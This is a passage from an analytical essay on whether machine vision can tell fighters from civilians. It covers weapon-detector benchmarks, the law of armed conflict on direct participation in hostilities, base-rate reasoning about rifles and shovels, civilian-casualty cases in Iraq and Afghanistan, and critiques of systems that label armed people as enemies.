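None of these studies tested software and trained observers on the same infrared images. Aljawaheri and colleagues write that AI already performs about as well as people, or better, at various visual tasks, but they did not test people. No published study seems to have compared people and machines at recognising held objects in infrared images, so Scharre's prediction that machines will do better appears to be untested.

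The existing scores cannot show whether machines or people recognise held weapons better, because they measure different things. Adomeit's observers knew where to look and chose from a list of names. A detector also has to find the object, may return no answer, and gets a score that depends partly on where it draws the bounding box. A mean average precision of 98% therefore does not show that a detector is better than an observer who names 90% of the objects correctly.

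Researchers could compare a classifier with people using the blurred images of held objects that Moyer and colleagues showed to observers. They could train the classifier on other examples of those objects, then test it on the same images at the same levels of blur. The results would show at what level of detail, if any, the classifier starts to outperform people.

### Missing rakes and changing temperatures

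Datasets for testing people include objects that could be mistaken for weapons, which most datasets for machines lack. *Handheld threat object identification performance of 2D visible imagery* (Krapels, Driggers and colleagues, 2005), an experiment with visible images, deliberately included both weapons and objects that observers might confuse with them, such as a hand grenade and a mobile phone. *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (2025) uses 15,251 images in three classes, all weapons: guns, heavy weapons such as rifles, and knives. Muñoz and colleagues did film phones and keys, but neither looks much like a rifle.

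Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested their detector on an existing dataset from a terahertz scanner, which uses longer waves than infrared to see through clothes. Besides weapons, the dataset contains phones, wallets, key chains and water bottles, which could have served as look-alikes. However, the researchers evaluated only the classes they regarded as weapons, which included cigarette lighters. Even without the look-alikes, the lenient score was only 66.6%.

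A detector with no class for rakes can still treat a rake as background rather than call it a weapon, but if its training images contained no rakes, it wasn't trained to do so. The earlier example of people carrying long objects at night assumed an error rate of 5% for rakes, poles and shovels, but none of these tests measures the actual rate.

Temperature can also make thermal detection fail. A hidden gun shows up in a thermal image because it is cooler than the body and cools the cloth in front of it. Muñoz and colleagues explain that a recently hidden gun may not have cooled the cloth yet, while one that has been against the body for a long time may have warmed up. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest having people walk through a temperature-controlled area first, which might work at an airport but not in an alleyway.

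Armed forces also have fewer suitable images than most developers. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, points out that open sources contain many labelled pictures of dogs but few of infantry fighting vehicles. A detector for one region needs pictures of the tools and weapons people there carry and the clothes they wear, preferably in every season. Even a large public dataset may contain few of these.

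### Objects designed to deceive

People can also cause errors deliberately. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle designed so that Google's image classifier would mistake it for a rifle, though any person would recognise it as a turtle. Kwik recounts that the classifier labelled photographs of it as a rifle with around 90% certainty, even when the researchers turned it around.

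An enemy could exploit such errors. Kwik imagines a force that makes an autonomous system classify handbags near a busy market as rifles, so that the system fires at shoppers instead of soldiers. He also describes uniform patches that make a system classify soldiers as civilians. The turtle experiment used ordinary photographs, so it does not prove that the same trick would work on a thermal detector, for which temperature matters more than colour. It does show that a system can be highly confident and still wrong, and that a good score on ordinary images is weak evidence of how a system will classify objects designed to fool it.

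### Finding and correcting the errors

The main reason to think machines can learn to recognise a held weapon is not their current scores but that testers can easily establish what a person is holding. They can film a volunteer with a rake from a drone on a cold night and again after a hot day, and count how often the software reports a rifle. If there are too many false reports, developers can add similar images to the training set and repeat the test with other volunteers in another place. They can also invite specialists to try to deceive the system, although nobody can test every possible deception.

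Gallagher and Oughton made such a correction by adding flipped, blurred and edge-enhanced copies of their pictures to the training set, and the average score of the three aerial detectors rose from about 63% to 90%. The infrared and blended detectors trained without these copies mistook some trees for cars in the night video. Those trained with the copies made no such mistakes in the woods beside the highway, but the infrared detector still missed about two-thirds of the oncoming cars.

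If the image lacks the necessary detail or a coat hides the object, the software should report that the image is not clear enough to identify the object. Testers can check this by counting how often the software gives a confident answer about an object it could not have recognised.

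## When may a person lawfully be attacked?

Once the people watching the alleyway have established that the object is a rifle, they first have to know whether the law of armed conflict permits an attack. The law permits attacks on members of an enemy fighting force and on civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting at that moment. Holding a weapon doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target, so a farmer guarding his house with a rifle normally may not be attacked. An army cook may be attacked even if he is unarmed, because he belongs to the enemy force.

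### What the treaty requires

The main rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), adopted in 1977 for international conflicts. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so American lawyers argue about which of its rules are also customary law. Customary rules bind states because states generally follow them out of a sense of legal obligation.

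Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They must direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 43, combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains. They have a right to take part in hostilities, so an enemy who captures them may hold them as prisoners of war but may not prosecute them for lawful acts of war.

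Article 50 defines civilians as more or less everyone who doesn't belong to the armed forces. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one. Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaty does not define what counts as a direct part.

Article 44(3) does refer to weapons. It requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they are attacking or preparing to attack. If the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, they keep their status only if they carry their arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them moving into position. Carrying a rifle openly can therefore preserve a combatant's status, but it doesn't make a civilian a combatant.

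Article 41 prohibits attacks on anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. This protection applies only if the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. An attacker who fails to recognise that a person is protected may still break the rule if he should have recognised it.

What an attacker should recognise depends on what the attacker can find out. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends the legality of autonomous weapons, compares soldiers clearing a trench with the crew of a helicopter overhead. The soldiers can hear a wounded man scream and look at him before they fire, but the crew may be unable to tell that he is hurt. The article takes this standard from a trial of German generals after the Second World War, where the judges assessed a commander's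 decision by the information reasonably available to him at the time.

The same article argues that machines can respect surrender, because the treaty requires a person to express it clearly, so nobody has to guess at secret intentions. Software can recognise raised hands and discarded weapons, but a white flag may not show up on a thermal camera.

### Armies and armed groups

The category of combatant suits state armies because national law determines who belongs to them and uniforms show it. A soldier remains a combatant whatever his job. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that when two such armies fight, telling lawful from unlawful targets is often a matter of object recognition, since a weapon has to recognise a tank or clothing that matches an enemy uniform.

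In a conflict between a government and an armed group, members of the group do not have a combatant's right to fight, so the government may prosecute them for fighting. The treaties never define who counts as a member. Some people join by choice, some serve because the group forces them to, and others have ties through a clan or family. Many groups have political and humanitarian wings as well as an armed one.

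The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to settle who may be attacked in such conflicts, and for how long. Between 2003 and 2008 it held five meetings, each with 40 to 50 legal experts. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) set out the ICRC's conclusions. The guidance does not bind states, and the experts did not agree on all of it.

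Melzer proposes that a person belongs to an armed group, for the purpose of targeting, if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his lasting role in the group is to prepare, carry out or command acts that amount to direct participation. Someone whom the group has recruited, trained and equipped for this role may qualify before his first attack. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists and weapons smugglers remain civilians, unless their role also includes direct participation. Melzer rejects the alternative of treating members of armed groups as civilians who fight all the time, because one side's entire army would then consist of civilians.

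| Person | What makes an attack lawful | When the protection returns |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a state's armed forces | Membership, except for medical personnel and chaplains | On leaving active duty, surrendering or becoming too badly hurt to fight |
| Fighter in an armed group | Continuous combat function | On giving up that function, surrendering or becoming too badly hurt to fight |
| Civilian | Direct participation in a specific act | When the act ends, including any return from it |

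A camera may capture some evidence of a continuous combat function, such as a distinctive sign or certain weapons. More often, attackers have to infer that function from a person's record of conduct, such as repeated attacks that suggest a permanent role. A single image of a man with a rifle does not show that record.

### Three tests for a direct part in hostilities

For civilians, Melzer proposes three tests, and an act must pass all of them to count as direct participation.

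To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects from attack. Likely harm is enough, so planting a bomb can meet the threshold even if the bomb doesn't explode. Military harm doesn't have to be violent. Melzer includes clearing the enemy's mines and tapping its high command's telephones. A civilian who refuses to act as an informant does not reach the threshold, whatever his reasons.

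Direct causation requires the act to bring about the harm in one step. People who grow food for fighters or make their ammunition cause harm only indirectly, even if the fighters could not manage without them. But one of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. An act also counts as direct if it is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that causes the harm in one step. In Melzer's example of a drone strike, the person who illuminates the target and the radio operator who passes on the orders take a direct part, as does the person who fires. Direct causation does not depend on how close the act is to the harm in time or space, so setting a timed bomb counts and delivering food to the firing line does not.

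An act has a belligerent nexus if it is specifically designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. The test is what an observer could reasonably understand the act's purpose to be, and personal motives rarely matter. Bank robbers who shoot at police do not meet this test, nor do thieves who steal army equipment for themselves or civilians who use necessary force against soldiers who come to loot or rape.

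Scharre's villagers, who carry rifles to protect themselves from thieves and bandits, also fail this test. A villager who shoots a bandit directly causes serious harm, but he isn't helping one party to the conflict against another. A villager who only carries a rifle doesn't even meet the threshold of harm.

### The man with the shovel

A civilian digging a drain harms nobody, so he keeps his protection from attack. This holds even if he is digging at night beside a road that military convoys use, although people watching him may reasonably become suspicious. But if he has a continuous combat function in an armed group, soldiers may attack him while he digs, because his role, rather than his current activity, makes him a lawful target.

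A civilian who digs a hole for a roadside bomb probably meets all three tests. An explosion under a patrol is likely to cause enough harm. Although digging the hole harms no one by itself, it is an integral part of planting that bomb, and Melzer treats preparation as participation when it serves a specific hostile act, even one planned for the next day. The nexus is present if the man is helping an armed group against the army, but not if he is a criminal who wants to kill a business rival. In that case, the rules for police work and self-defence govern any use of force.

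Small differences in the facts change the answer. Melzer classes hiding weapons as general preparation, so a man who buries rifles for unspecified future use normally keeps his protection from attack. He also says that a driver who does not know his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb remains protected. By the same reasoning, so does a labourer who is paid to dig a hole and does not know what will go into it. These holes may look the same from the air, and how likely any of them is to be for a bomb depends on the evidence.

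The walk home is harder to classify. Melzer counts the return from an attack as part of the act while it remains an integral part of the operation. The return ends when the person has physically separated himself from the operation, for instance by storing or hiding the equipment and going back to other activities. This moment may be visible when the equipment is a rifle, but it is harder to see with a shovel, which is also a farm tool. If the man stops at his field and starts clearing a ditch, he may still be holding the shovel he used for the bomb, but he is no longer returning from an attack. He has regained his protection, though the authorities may still arrest and prosecute him.

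Scharre used the term "enemy combatant" for the person whom the watchers have just seen planting a bomb. Legally, he may well be a civilian who has temporarily lost his protection from attack. The distinction has little effect while he is planting the bomb, but it determines whether soldiers may attack him while he is eating breakfast the next day.

### The revolving door and other objections

Under this reading, a man who plants a bomb every Monday regains his protection from attack every Monday evening. Lawyers call this the "revolving door". Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, published a critical analysis of the guidance, and *And for Such Time as* (Boothby, 2010) discusses its rules on preparation, return and the revolving door.

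Melzer defends the revolving door as a deliberate part of the law, because it prevents attacks on people who pose no military threat at the time. In 2006, however, an Israeli court had held that a civilian who makes a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of attacks loses his immunity for the whole chain, because it regarded his rest between attacks as preparation for the next one. Melzer answers that soldiers cannot reliably tell whether someone who is doing nothing hostile today has attacked repeatedly and intends to do so again.

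The disagreement depends partly on how good the evidence is, and a rule for all soldiers has to cover both strong and weak evidence. If the watchers have followed the same man through four bombings, the court's reasoning is attractive, and Melzer's own rules might let them conclude that he has a continuous combat function. But allowing soldiers to attack him at any time would put other farmers at risk if the only evidence is one old sighting of someone who resembles him.

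The ICRC's experts also disagreed about bomb-makers. Melzer considers assembling and storing a bomb in a workshop to be indirect participation, so the maker may keep his protection from attack while the man who buries the bomb loses it. Some experts thought that building improvised bombs could go beyond general support and become preparation for a particular attack.

Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the ICRC's approach with that of the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual. American military lawyers describe direct participation more broadly, to include acts that effectively and substantially contribute to an enemy's ability to fight. They weigh several circumstances together, including how close the act is to the fighting. Under the manual, assembling a bomb near the place or time of its use can count, and civilians who repeatedly take part don't regain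 their protection between attacks. An American commander might therefore regard the Monday bomber as a lawful target on Tuesday, whereas the ICRC would do so only if he had a continuous combat function.

### What to do when there is doubt

Neither Article 50 nor the ICRC's guidance sets a percentage for doubt. Melzer says that soldiers need less certainty than a criminal court, and that how much they need depends on the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a wrong decision would do to their own side or to protected people. He applies the presumption of protection both to doubt about whether a person is a civilian and to doubt about whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation. Before an attack, soldiers must do everything feasible to check both.

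Whatever the exact standard is, a rifle alone would leave a great deal of doubt in the farming district described earlier, where only one in five people with rifles was a fighter. Soldiers there would need other evidence before treating someone with a rifle as a fighter.

The Defense Department at first rejected the presumption of civilian status. It asserted in the 2015 edition of its manual that customary law contained no such legal presumption, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy. The department's lawyers also worried that a presumption would put civilians at greater risk, presumably because fighters would gain more by posing as civilians.

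On 31 July 2023 the Department of Defense changed its position. A second Lieber Institute commentary, also titled *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, quotes the new text, which requires commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The presumption is a starting point for a commander's good-faith judgement. The department also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, but said in its announcement that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

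The new wording doesn't specify how strongly the information must indicate a military objective. A former adviser on targeting, writing in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, objects that some doubt almost always exists in such operations, and that it isn't useful for lawyers to tell a commander to presume civilian status unless they also say how certain the commander must be to overcome that presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, likewise calls the changes significant but confusing to put into practice. A commander who already demanded good evidence may decide exactly as before. The change matters more for someone who might have taken a lack of proof that a man was a civilian as a reason to attack him.

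### Hostile intent and positive identification

Soldiers on patrol usually work from rules of engagement, which are orders about when they may use force. The standing American rules of 2005 define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others those forces must protect. They define hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of such force. Soldiers may defend themselves against either. Because they cannot observe intent directly, they infer it from conduct and circumstances, such as a man raising a rifle towards a checkpoint.

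A card that American troops carried in Iraq in 2003 described positive identification as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target. In this usage, the term covers the legal conclusion as well as the recognition of a face or an object that its name suggests. An analyst who is certain only that the object in the alleyway is a rifle has therefore not yet positively identified the person as a target.

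These terms can't replace the treaty tests. Melzer reports that the ICRC's experts agreed that hostile intent is not part of treaty law, and that they generally thought it "unhelpful, confusing or even dangerous" to define direct participation by it. Governments write rules of engagement for political and operational reasons as well as legal ones. The rules may forbid soldiers to shoot people whom the law would let them attack, and may allow self-defence against violence unrelated to the conflict.

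A bandit who aims at a patrol because he mistakes it for a rival gang shows hostile intent. The soldiers may defend themselves, but he is not taking a direct part in hostilities, because he isn't trying to help either side in the conflict. A fighter asleep in his camp shows no hostile intent, yet his continuous combat function makes him a lawful target. American commanders deal with such cases by declaring an enemy force hostile, which allows soldiers to attack its members without waiting for a threat. The soldiers still have to establish that a particular person is a member.

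### The girl with the goats

In his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes watching the border with a small team on a mountain in Afghanistan. A girl of about five or six came up from a village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the soldiers, often looking at them. They heard chirping and thought she was whistling to the goats, but later realised it had come from a radio. She had been reporting their position, and Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left.

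Scharre reads the law as permitting an attack on the girl, since it sets no minimum age for a lawful target and she was scouting for the enemy. The ICRC's tests mostly support him. Its experts discussed a woman who kept looking into a building where troops had taken cover so that she could show the attackers where the troops were. They thought the decisive point was how important her information was to the attack. The girl's reports could pass the tests of harm and direct causation in the same way. Melzer also says that children may lose their protection, because the belligerent nexus does not depend on a person's mental ability to take responsibility.

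The conclusion is less certain for two reasons. Melzer makes an exception for people who are totally unaware of their role, and a child of five may not understand what her reports are for. The soldiers also recognised the sound of the radio only afterwards. The legality of their decision depends on what they could reasonably have known while she was walking around them, when they had seen her strange route and her glances but thought the chirping was a whistle.

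Even if she had lost her protection, the ICRC's view is that the soldiers could not use unlimited force. Melzer argues that force must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. The experts disagreed sharply about this. Some held that soldiers may kill a lawful target only if they cannot capture the person, while others denied that the law of armed conflict imposes any duty to capture. None claimed that soldiers must take greater risks to spare such a person, or that they may kill when there is manifestly no military need.

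Scharre's team did not consider any of this. He recalls that when the soldiers later discussed what to do if something similar happened again, no one suggested shooting the girl.

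## What does a rifle or a shovel prove?

Carrying a rifle can be evidence that someone is a fighter, because fighters carry rifles more often than other people do, but it doesn't make him a lawful target. How much the rifle raises the probability that he is a fighter depends on how much more often fighters carry one, and on what share of the people in the area are fighters. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, combines these two factors.

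The rule starts from the odds before anyone has seen the rifle, meaning the number of fighters for each person who isn't one. It multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of fighters who carry rifles divided by the share of other people who do:

odds after seeing the rifle = odds before × (share of fighters with rifles ÷ share of others with rifles)

If fighters and civilians carry rifles equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing the rifle changes nothing.

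### Three hundred and twelve men with rifles

In an invented example, a district has 1,000 men, of whom 20 are fighters. Rifles are common, so 90% of the fighters and 30% of the other men carry one. That makes 18 fighters and 294 other men with rifles, so just under 6% of the 312 armed men are fighters.

The formula gives the same answer. The odds start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is 90% ÷ 30% = 3, so the odds for an armed man are 3 to 49.

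The watchers want to know the chance that a man with a rifle is a fighter, which is easy to confuse with the 90% chance that a fighter carries a rifle. Seeing a rifle raises the chance that a man is a fighter from 2% to almost 6%. A man without one has only about a 0.3% chance of being a fighter, though two of the fighters are among the unarmed men.

In the table below, the share of fighters who carry rifles stays at 90% while the other two numbers vary. Each entry is the share of armed men who are fighters.

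| Civilians who carry rifles | 20 fighters in 1,000 men | 200 fighters in 1,000 men | 900 fighters in 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 16% | 69% | 99% |
| 30% | 6% | 43% | 96% |

All these figures already assume perfect recognition of rifles.

Someone also has to choose the group that supplies the base rate, and this choice can matter more than the rifle. The man in the alleyway is one of the district's men, 2% of whom are fighters. He may also be one of the few men out after midnight near an army post, perhaps 20% of whom are fighters. If 30% of the civilians in each group carry rifles, the estimated chance that he is a fighter is 6% using the first group and 43% using the second. The smaller group describes him better, but the watchers will know the true status of very few people in it, so they have less reason to trust the 20%.

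### Where civilians keep rifles

Scharre's remark about thieves and bandits fits Iraq after the American-led invasion of 2003. The occupation authority introduced a weapons policy that June. Anyone who still had an unauthorised weapon after 14 June faced up to a year in confinement, according to *Iraq Weapons Policy Amnesty Period Ends First Week* (2003), a press release from CENTCOM, the American military command for the region. But people could keep small arms in homes and businesses, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (2003), the record of the UK Parliament. To take them out in public, they needed a temporary weapons card from coalition commanders.

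The small arms that Iraqis could keep included Kalashnikov rifles. Mother Jones (2003) reported that people had handed in only about 650 weapons by the deadline. The American general David McKiernan, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Will Restrict Civilian Gun Ownership in Iraq*, said that disarming the population completely was "neither practical nor necessary". *Shock at Iraq Gun Law* (Mohammed and Waleed, 2012) reported that the Iraqi government later allowed each home one rifle or pistol, which the owner was supposed to register with the police.

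Under the 2003 rules, a rifle at home was ordinary, but carrying one in the street was at least a reason to ask questions. The man carrying it might have a permit, might be ignoring the rule, or might be on the same side as the soldiers watching him. SpaceWar, a defence news site, reported that the ban exempted Kurdish militiamen who had fought alongside the coalition. A drone can't see a permit in someone's pocket, and even the soldiers who issued permits could lose track of them. IWPR's *Anger at Arms Confiscations* describes an Iraqi whose rifle and licence American soldiers had confiscated. When he came to collect them, the Americans told him they had no record of either.

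Even firing a rifle could be innocent. An article in the archive of Global Policy Forum describes how people in Baghdad celebrated a 4–1 football victory over North Korea with half an hour of automatic fire across the city. It also mentions reports that ordinary residents of Samarra took their own guns and joined an insurgent attack on an American convoy. The US military said that it had killed 54 guerrillas there, while Iraqi police said that only eight civilians had died. If the reports about the residents are right, a household rifle in Samarra was weak evidence that its owner was a combatant until the shooting began, when it became much stronger evidence.

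The number of guns in Iraq is hard to establish. The Christian Science Monitor gives an estimate of 9.75 million. It also gives a range of 28 to 50 guns "per person", which must mean per 100 people. Small Arms Survey (2005), a yearbook on firearms, repeats a cautious pre-war estimate of 7 to 8 million, which includes the army's weapons. Lafta, in *2003–2004 Conflict in Iraq*, reports that Iraqi men described gun ownership as dramatically higher after the invasion, but his survey did not measure it.

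None of these figures can go straight into Bayes' rule, which requires the share of civilians who carry a rifle in a particular kind of place at a particular hour. That may be far below the share who own one. A patrol that has spent months in a neighbourhood may know roughly what share carry rifles, but software trained on pictures of rifles won't have that figure unless someone supplies it.

### An emptied front line

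The right-hand column of the table is closer to conditions on parts of the front in Ukraine, where two uniformed armies face each other and most civilians have fled. If nine in ten men there are soldiers, a man has a 90% chance of being a soldier before anyone sees whether he carries a rifle. Seeing a rifle raises that chance to at least 96%.

It is also easier to check a system's answers there. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre says that in a war like this one an army could test its system and get good data, whereas in peacetime it has to guess what it will face. He also says the front lines hardly move and drones overhead see troops gathering for an attack. This should help an army learn who is usually where.

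But a soldier may be on either side. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers both carry Kalashnikov-type rifles, so seeing one gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 for "Russian" against "Ukrainian". Suppose 60 Russian and 40 Ukrainian soldiers are moving through a contested wood, all with similar rifles. Even if a classifier recognises every rifle, there is still a 40% chance that the man on a Ukrainian drone operator's screen is on the operator's own side. Helmets, vehicles, the direction of movement and the planned routes of friendly patrols would help the operator much more. A coloured armband would help by day, but a thermal camera doesn't record colour.

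The base rate also applies only to that strip. A drone that treats every armed man as an enemy soldier might make few mistakes among the trenches and many more in a town 20 kilometres behind them, where police officers and guards carry rifles too.

### Digging beside a road

A shovel is weaker evidence than a rifle, because farmers need shovels at least as much as bomb planters do. In Scharre's invented example, the watchers know that the person with the shovel is an enemy because they have just seen him plant a bomb.

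Over several months, 500 people dig beside a road at night, and five of them are planting bombs. Observers watch all 500. They report seeing a device buried by four of the five bombers (80%) and wrongly report the same of about one of the other 495 people (0.2%). So of the roughly five people they report, about 80% are planting bombs.

Each person digging at night beside the road had a 1% chance of being a bomb planter. Observers report seeing a device buried for 80% of bomb planters and 0.2% of innocent people, so a report has a likelihood ratio of 400, compared with 3 for the rifle. It raises the chance that the person is a bomb planter to 80%. One in five of the people reported is still innocent, and the observers miss one in five bomb planters.

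The result depends heavily on the 0.2% error rate for innocent diggers. If observers wrongly report 2% of them instead, they accuse about ten innocent people along with the four bomb planters, and fewer than 30% of their reports are right. The same happens if the error rate stays at 0.2% but ten times as many farmers are digging by the road. Observers who were reliable on a quiet road may therefore be wrong in most of their reports near irrigated fields in the planting season, even if they are just as careful.

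An American investigation in Afghanistan shows how an innocent digger can end up among the false reports. *In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020) quotes from its findings. On the morning of 15 June 2008, Naiz Mohamed and his son were clearing sediment from an irrigation ditch beside a road in Paktika province and putting in large rocks to stop water from seeping away. Four soldiers watched them through several scopes, but none could see from the observation post that there was a trench. They saw two men by a road, taking earth out of the ground and putting something in.

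At 8 a.m. the company commander authorised warning shots to find out whether the two men were a threat. The men kept digging. Two minutes later he ordered the squad to shoot them. A bullet hit Mohamed in the chest, and he died at 8:03. His son was unharmed. Soldiers who went to the site found the ditch but no bomb.

Warning shots can serve as a test only if bomb planters and farmers tend to react differently. After the men failed to react to the shots, the company commander gave the order to kill. The commander who reviewed the case wrote that the lack of reaction was not what he would expect from an enemy, and that the company commander should have moved his soldiers to get a better view. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one bomb planter in ten would keep digging after a warning shot, and one farmer in five, since a farmer may not realise that the shot has anything to do with him.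 The likelihood ratio is one half. If the soldiers had been 80% sure before the shots that the men were planting a bomb, the lack of reaction should have lowered that to about 67%.

The soldiers also had evidence from the men's location, about 25 metres from the road. The investigating officer noted that this was an unlikely place for a bomb meant for vehicles, and that apart from the digging and filling, the men's actions did not fit enemy tactics. Agreement among the four observers added little support for the suspicion, because they were all at one post and none could see the trench.

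The US Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), which the government has released with many passages blacked out, discusses two later incidents, both in February 2010, under the label "suspected IED emplacers", military language for people thought to be planting improvised bombs. The study lists them among cases in which a broad reading of hostile intent contributed to civilian casualties. On 10 February a patrol saw several people and vehicles with a machine gun and a number of AK-47s. The 15 February incident happened during a joint American and Afghan patrol in the village of Tirrenan, in southern Afghanistan.

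*NATO Confirms Kandahar Air Strike Killed Five Civilians*, a report on the news site Antiwar.com, describes a strike on people NATO had assumed were planting a bomb. NATO admitted killing five civilians and wounding two more. The patrol at Tirrenan included the kind of air force team that directs air strikes, so this may be the same event.

Sometimes the facts remain in dispute. In October 2012 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ISAF (2012), said it might have accidentally killed three civilians in Helmand province during an operation against suspected bomb planters. The Nation's *More Civilians Slaughtered in Afghanistan in US Airstrike* evidently describes the same deaths, and gives the victims' ages as 12, 10 and 8. One man said the children had been collecting dung, and that he had seen several holes, apparently dug for mines, but no men's bodies. A district governor said the soldiers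 had watched real bomb planters and killed two of them, and that shrapnel had hit the children nearby. If the governor was right, the soldiers judged the digging correctly, and their mistake was to overlook the children or accept the risk to them.

In another disputed case, the two sides disagreed about the objects themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Afghan police claim US airstrike killed five farmers* reports that a police chief in Kandahar province described the dead as farmers loading cucumbers into a taxi late at night, while a US spokeswoman said they were militants putting explosives into a van. A camera or classifier that could tell cucumbers from explosives might have settled the matter.

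We can't tell from these cases how often observers wrongly report that someone is planting a bomb. To calculate that, an army would need to know how many innocent people its soldiers had watched digging, including those they correctly left alone. It would also have to find out who the dead were. In Mohamed's case, soldiers walked over to the ditch and an officer interviewed his family and neighbours, which is how they learned he was innocent. Mahanty and his colleagues reviewed more than 220 American investigations and found that investigators had interviewed civilians in only one in five. If nobody checks, a dead farmer can stay in the records as a bomb planter, which makes the observers look more accurate than they are.

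Mistakes may also change how innocent people behave. The US Department of Defense study says that after such incidents, farmers several provinces away feared that soldiers would kill them in their fields. A frightened farmer may work at odd hours or run when he hears a helicopter. If soldiers take running as a sign of guilt, earlier mistakes will make later ones more likely.

### A network that labels armed people as terrorists

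*HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (Sawarkar, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that infers from a weapon that a person is an enemy. The engineers, from a technical institute in Mumbai, designed a wheeled robot with a camera and a small drone on its back. An operator steers the robot from a safe distance and watches its video through virtual-reality goggles. According to the abstract, the system identifies people "with malevolent intent".

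Like many weapon detectors, the software looks for a person first and then classifies that part of the frame. The engineers took a neural network that other researchers had trained on 1.2 million photographs of everyday things, replaced its last layer, and trained it further on pictures with and without firearms. If the network finds no gun, the operator sees a green box around the person, who counts as a civilian. If the network finds a gun, the box is red, and a number above the box gives the "percent probability" that the person is a terrorist.

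The network could not have learned from its training who is a terrorist. The training pictures differed in whether they contained a weapon, so at best the number measures the network's confidence that a weapon is present. The engineers acknowledge this: "A probable terrorist is a human with a gun in our model." They mention facial expression and gait as other possible signs but don't use them. The conclusion that an armed person is a terrorist therefore comes from the name they gave the class, and training on more guns would not test it.

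In the district with 312 armed men, a perfect version of this network would put a red box around each of them, perhaps with a number close to 100%, although fewer than 6% of them are fighters. It would put a green box around the two fighters without rifles and around a man burying a bomb with a shovel.

The actual network had an error rate of 40% on noisy video. If that rate were the same for armed and unarmed men, the network would flag about 462 of the 1,000 men. About 12 of those flagged, or 2.5%, would be fighters, hardly better than the 2% that the operator would get by picking men at random.

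The label "terrorist" would be reasonable in some settings, such as hostage-taking, one of the uses the engineers had in mind. If terrorists are holding unarmed people in a building and no police have gone in, nearly everyone with a gun is a terrorist, and the operator knows this before the robot enters. Once an armed police team follows the robot inside, the label is wrong for every officer. Sawarkar and colleagues leave distinguishing an armed serviceman from an unknown armed person to future work. They also leave the final decision to the operator, but his goggles display "terrorist" when the network has detected only a gun.

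Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) argue in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* that armed forces increasingly fight a "one-dimensional, digital representation of the enemy". The Mumbai system is an unusually literal case, since its only dimension is whether the person has a gun. A more accurate display would show "rifle" and the network's confidence in that label, so the operator would still have to ask who carries rifles in this place. The engineers also suggest comparing faces with a database, which would add information about the person, though someone would first have to decide whose faces belong in it.

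## Can behaviour and contacts show a machine who is a fighter?

The Mumbai network classified people by whether they had a gun. Other systems use more of the context that Scharre considers decisive, such as how people move, how they respond to a warning, where their phones go and whom they call. Computers handle this kind of information well, but a program needs reliable data on who is a fighter before it can learn which patterns matter.

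### Scoring the way something moves

One approach starts from assumptions about how attackers move. Biswas and Nene (2014), in *Hostile Intent Enumeration using Soft Computing Techniques*, describe an American patent of this kind. The user draws a zone around whatever needs protection. When someone enters the zone, the program keeps track of their distance from the target, their distance from other places they might be heading for, and a "movement inefficiency index":

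index = distance travelled since entering the zone ÷ straight-line distance from the point of entry

Someone who walks straight ahead has an index of 1, while someone who walks 600 metres and ends up 200 metres from where they came in has an index of 3. The program uses these measurements to calculate the probability that the person will attack, sabotage or steal the target. The user decides how high that probability must be before anyone reacts.

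The girl who circled Scharre's team with two goats would have had a high index, but so would a girl only grazing her goats. The program would measure both walks correctly, but any conclusion about the girls' intentions would come from its designers' assumptions about how hostile people behave.

Biswas and Nene, who worked at an Indian university and a defence ministry institute, object that fixed assumptions can't keep up with new tactics. They propose a neural network that learns from past attacks. In a 2014 paper, they outline the idea for ships and call it accurate, but report no test. *Hostile Intent Identification by Movement Pattern Analysis* (Biswas and Nene, 2015) adds the details and a simulation.

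The network receives the X and Y coordinates of every object in an area at one moment. For each object it returns a number between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the object is about to commit a hostile act. The training data consists of logs from earlier attacks, with hostile objects labelled 1 and the others 0. Despite the paper's title, coordinates from one moment don't show movement, since a boat leaving a harbour and a boat approaching it can be in the same place. Biswas and Nene say developers could add speed and direction.

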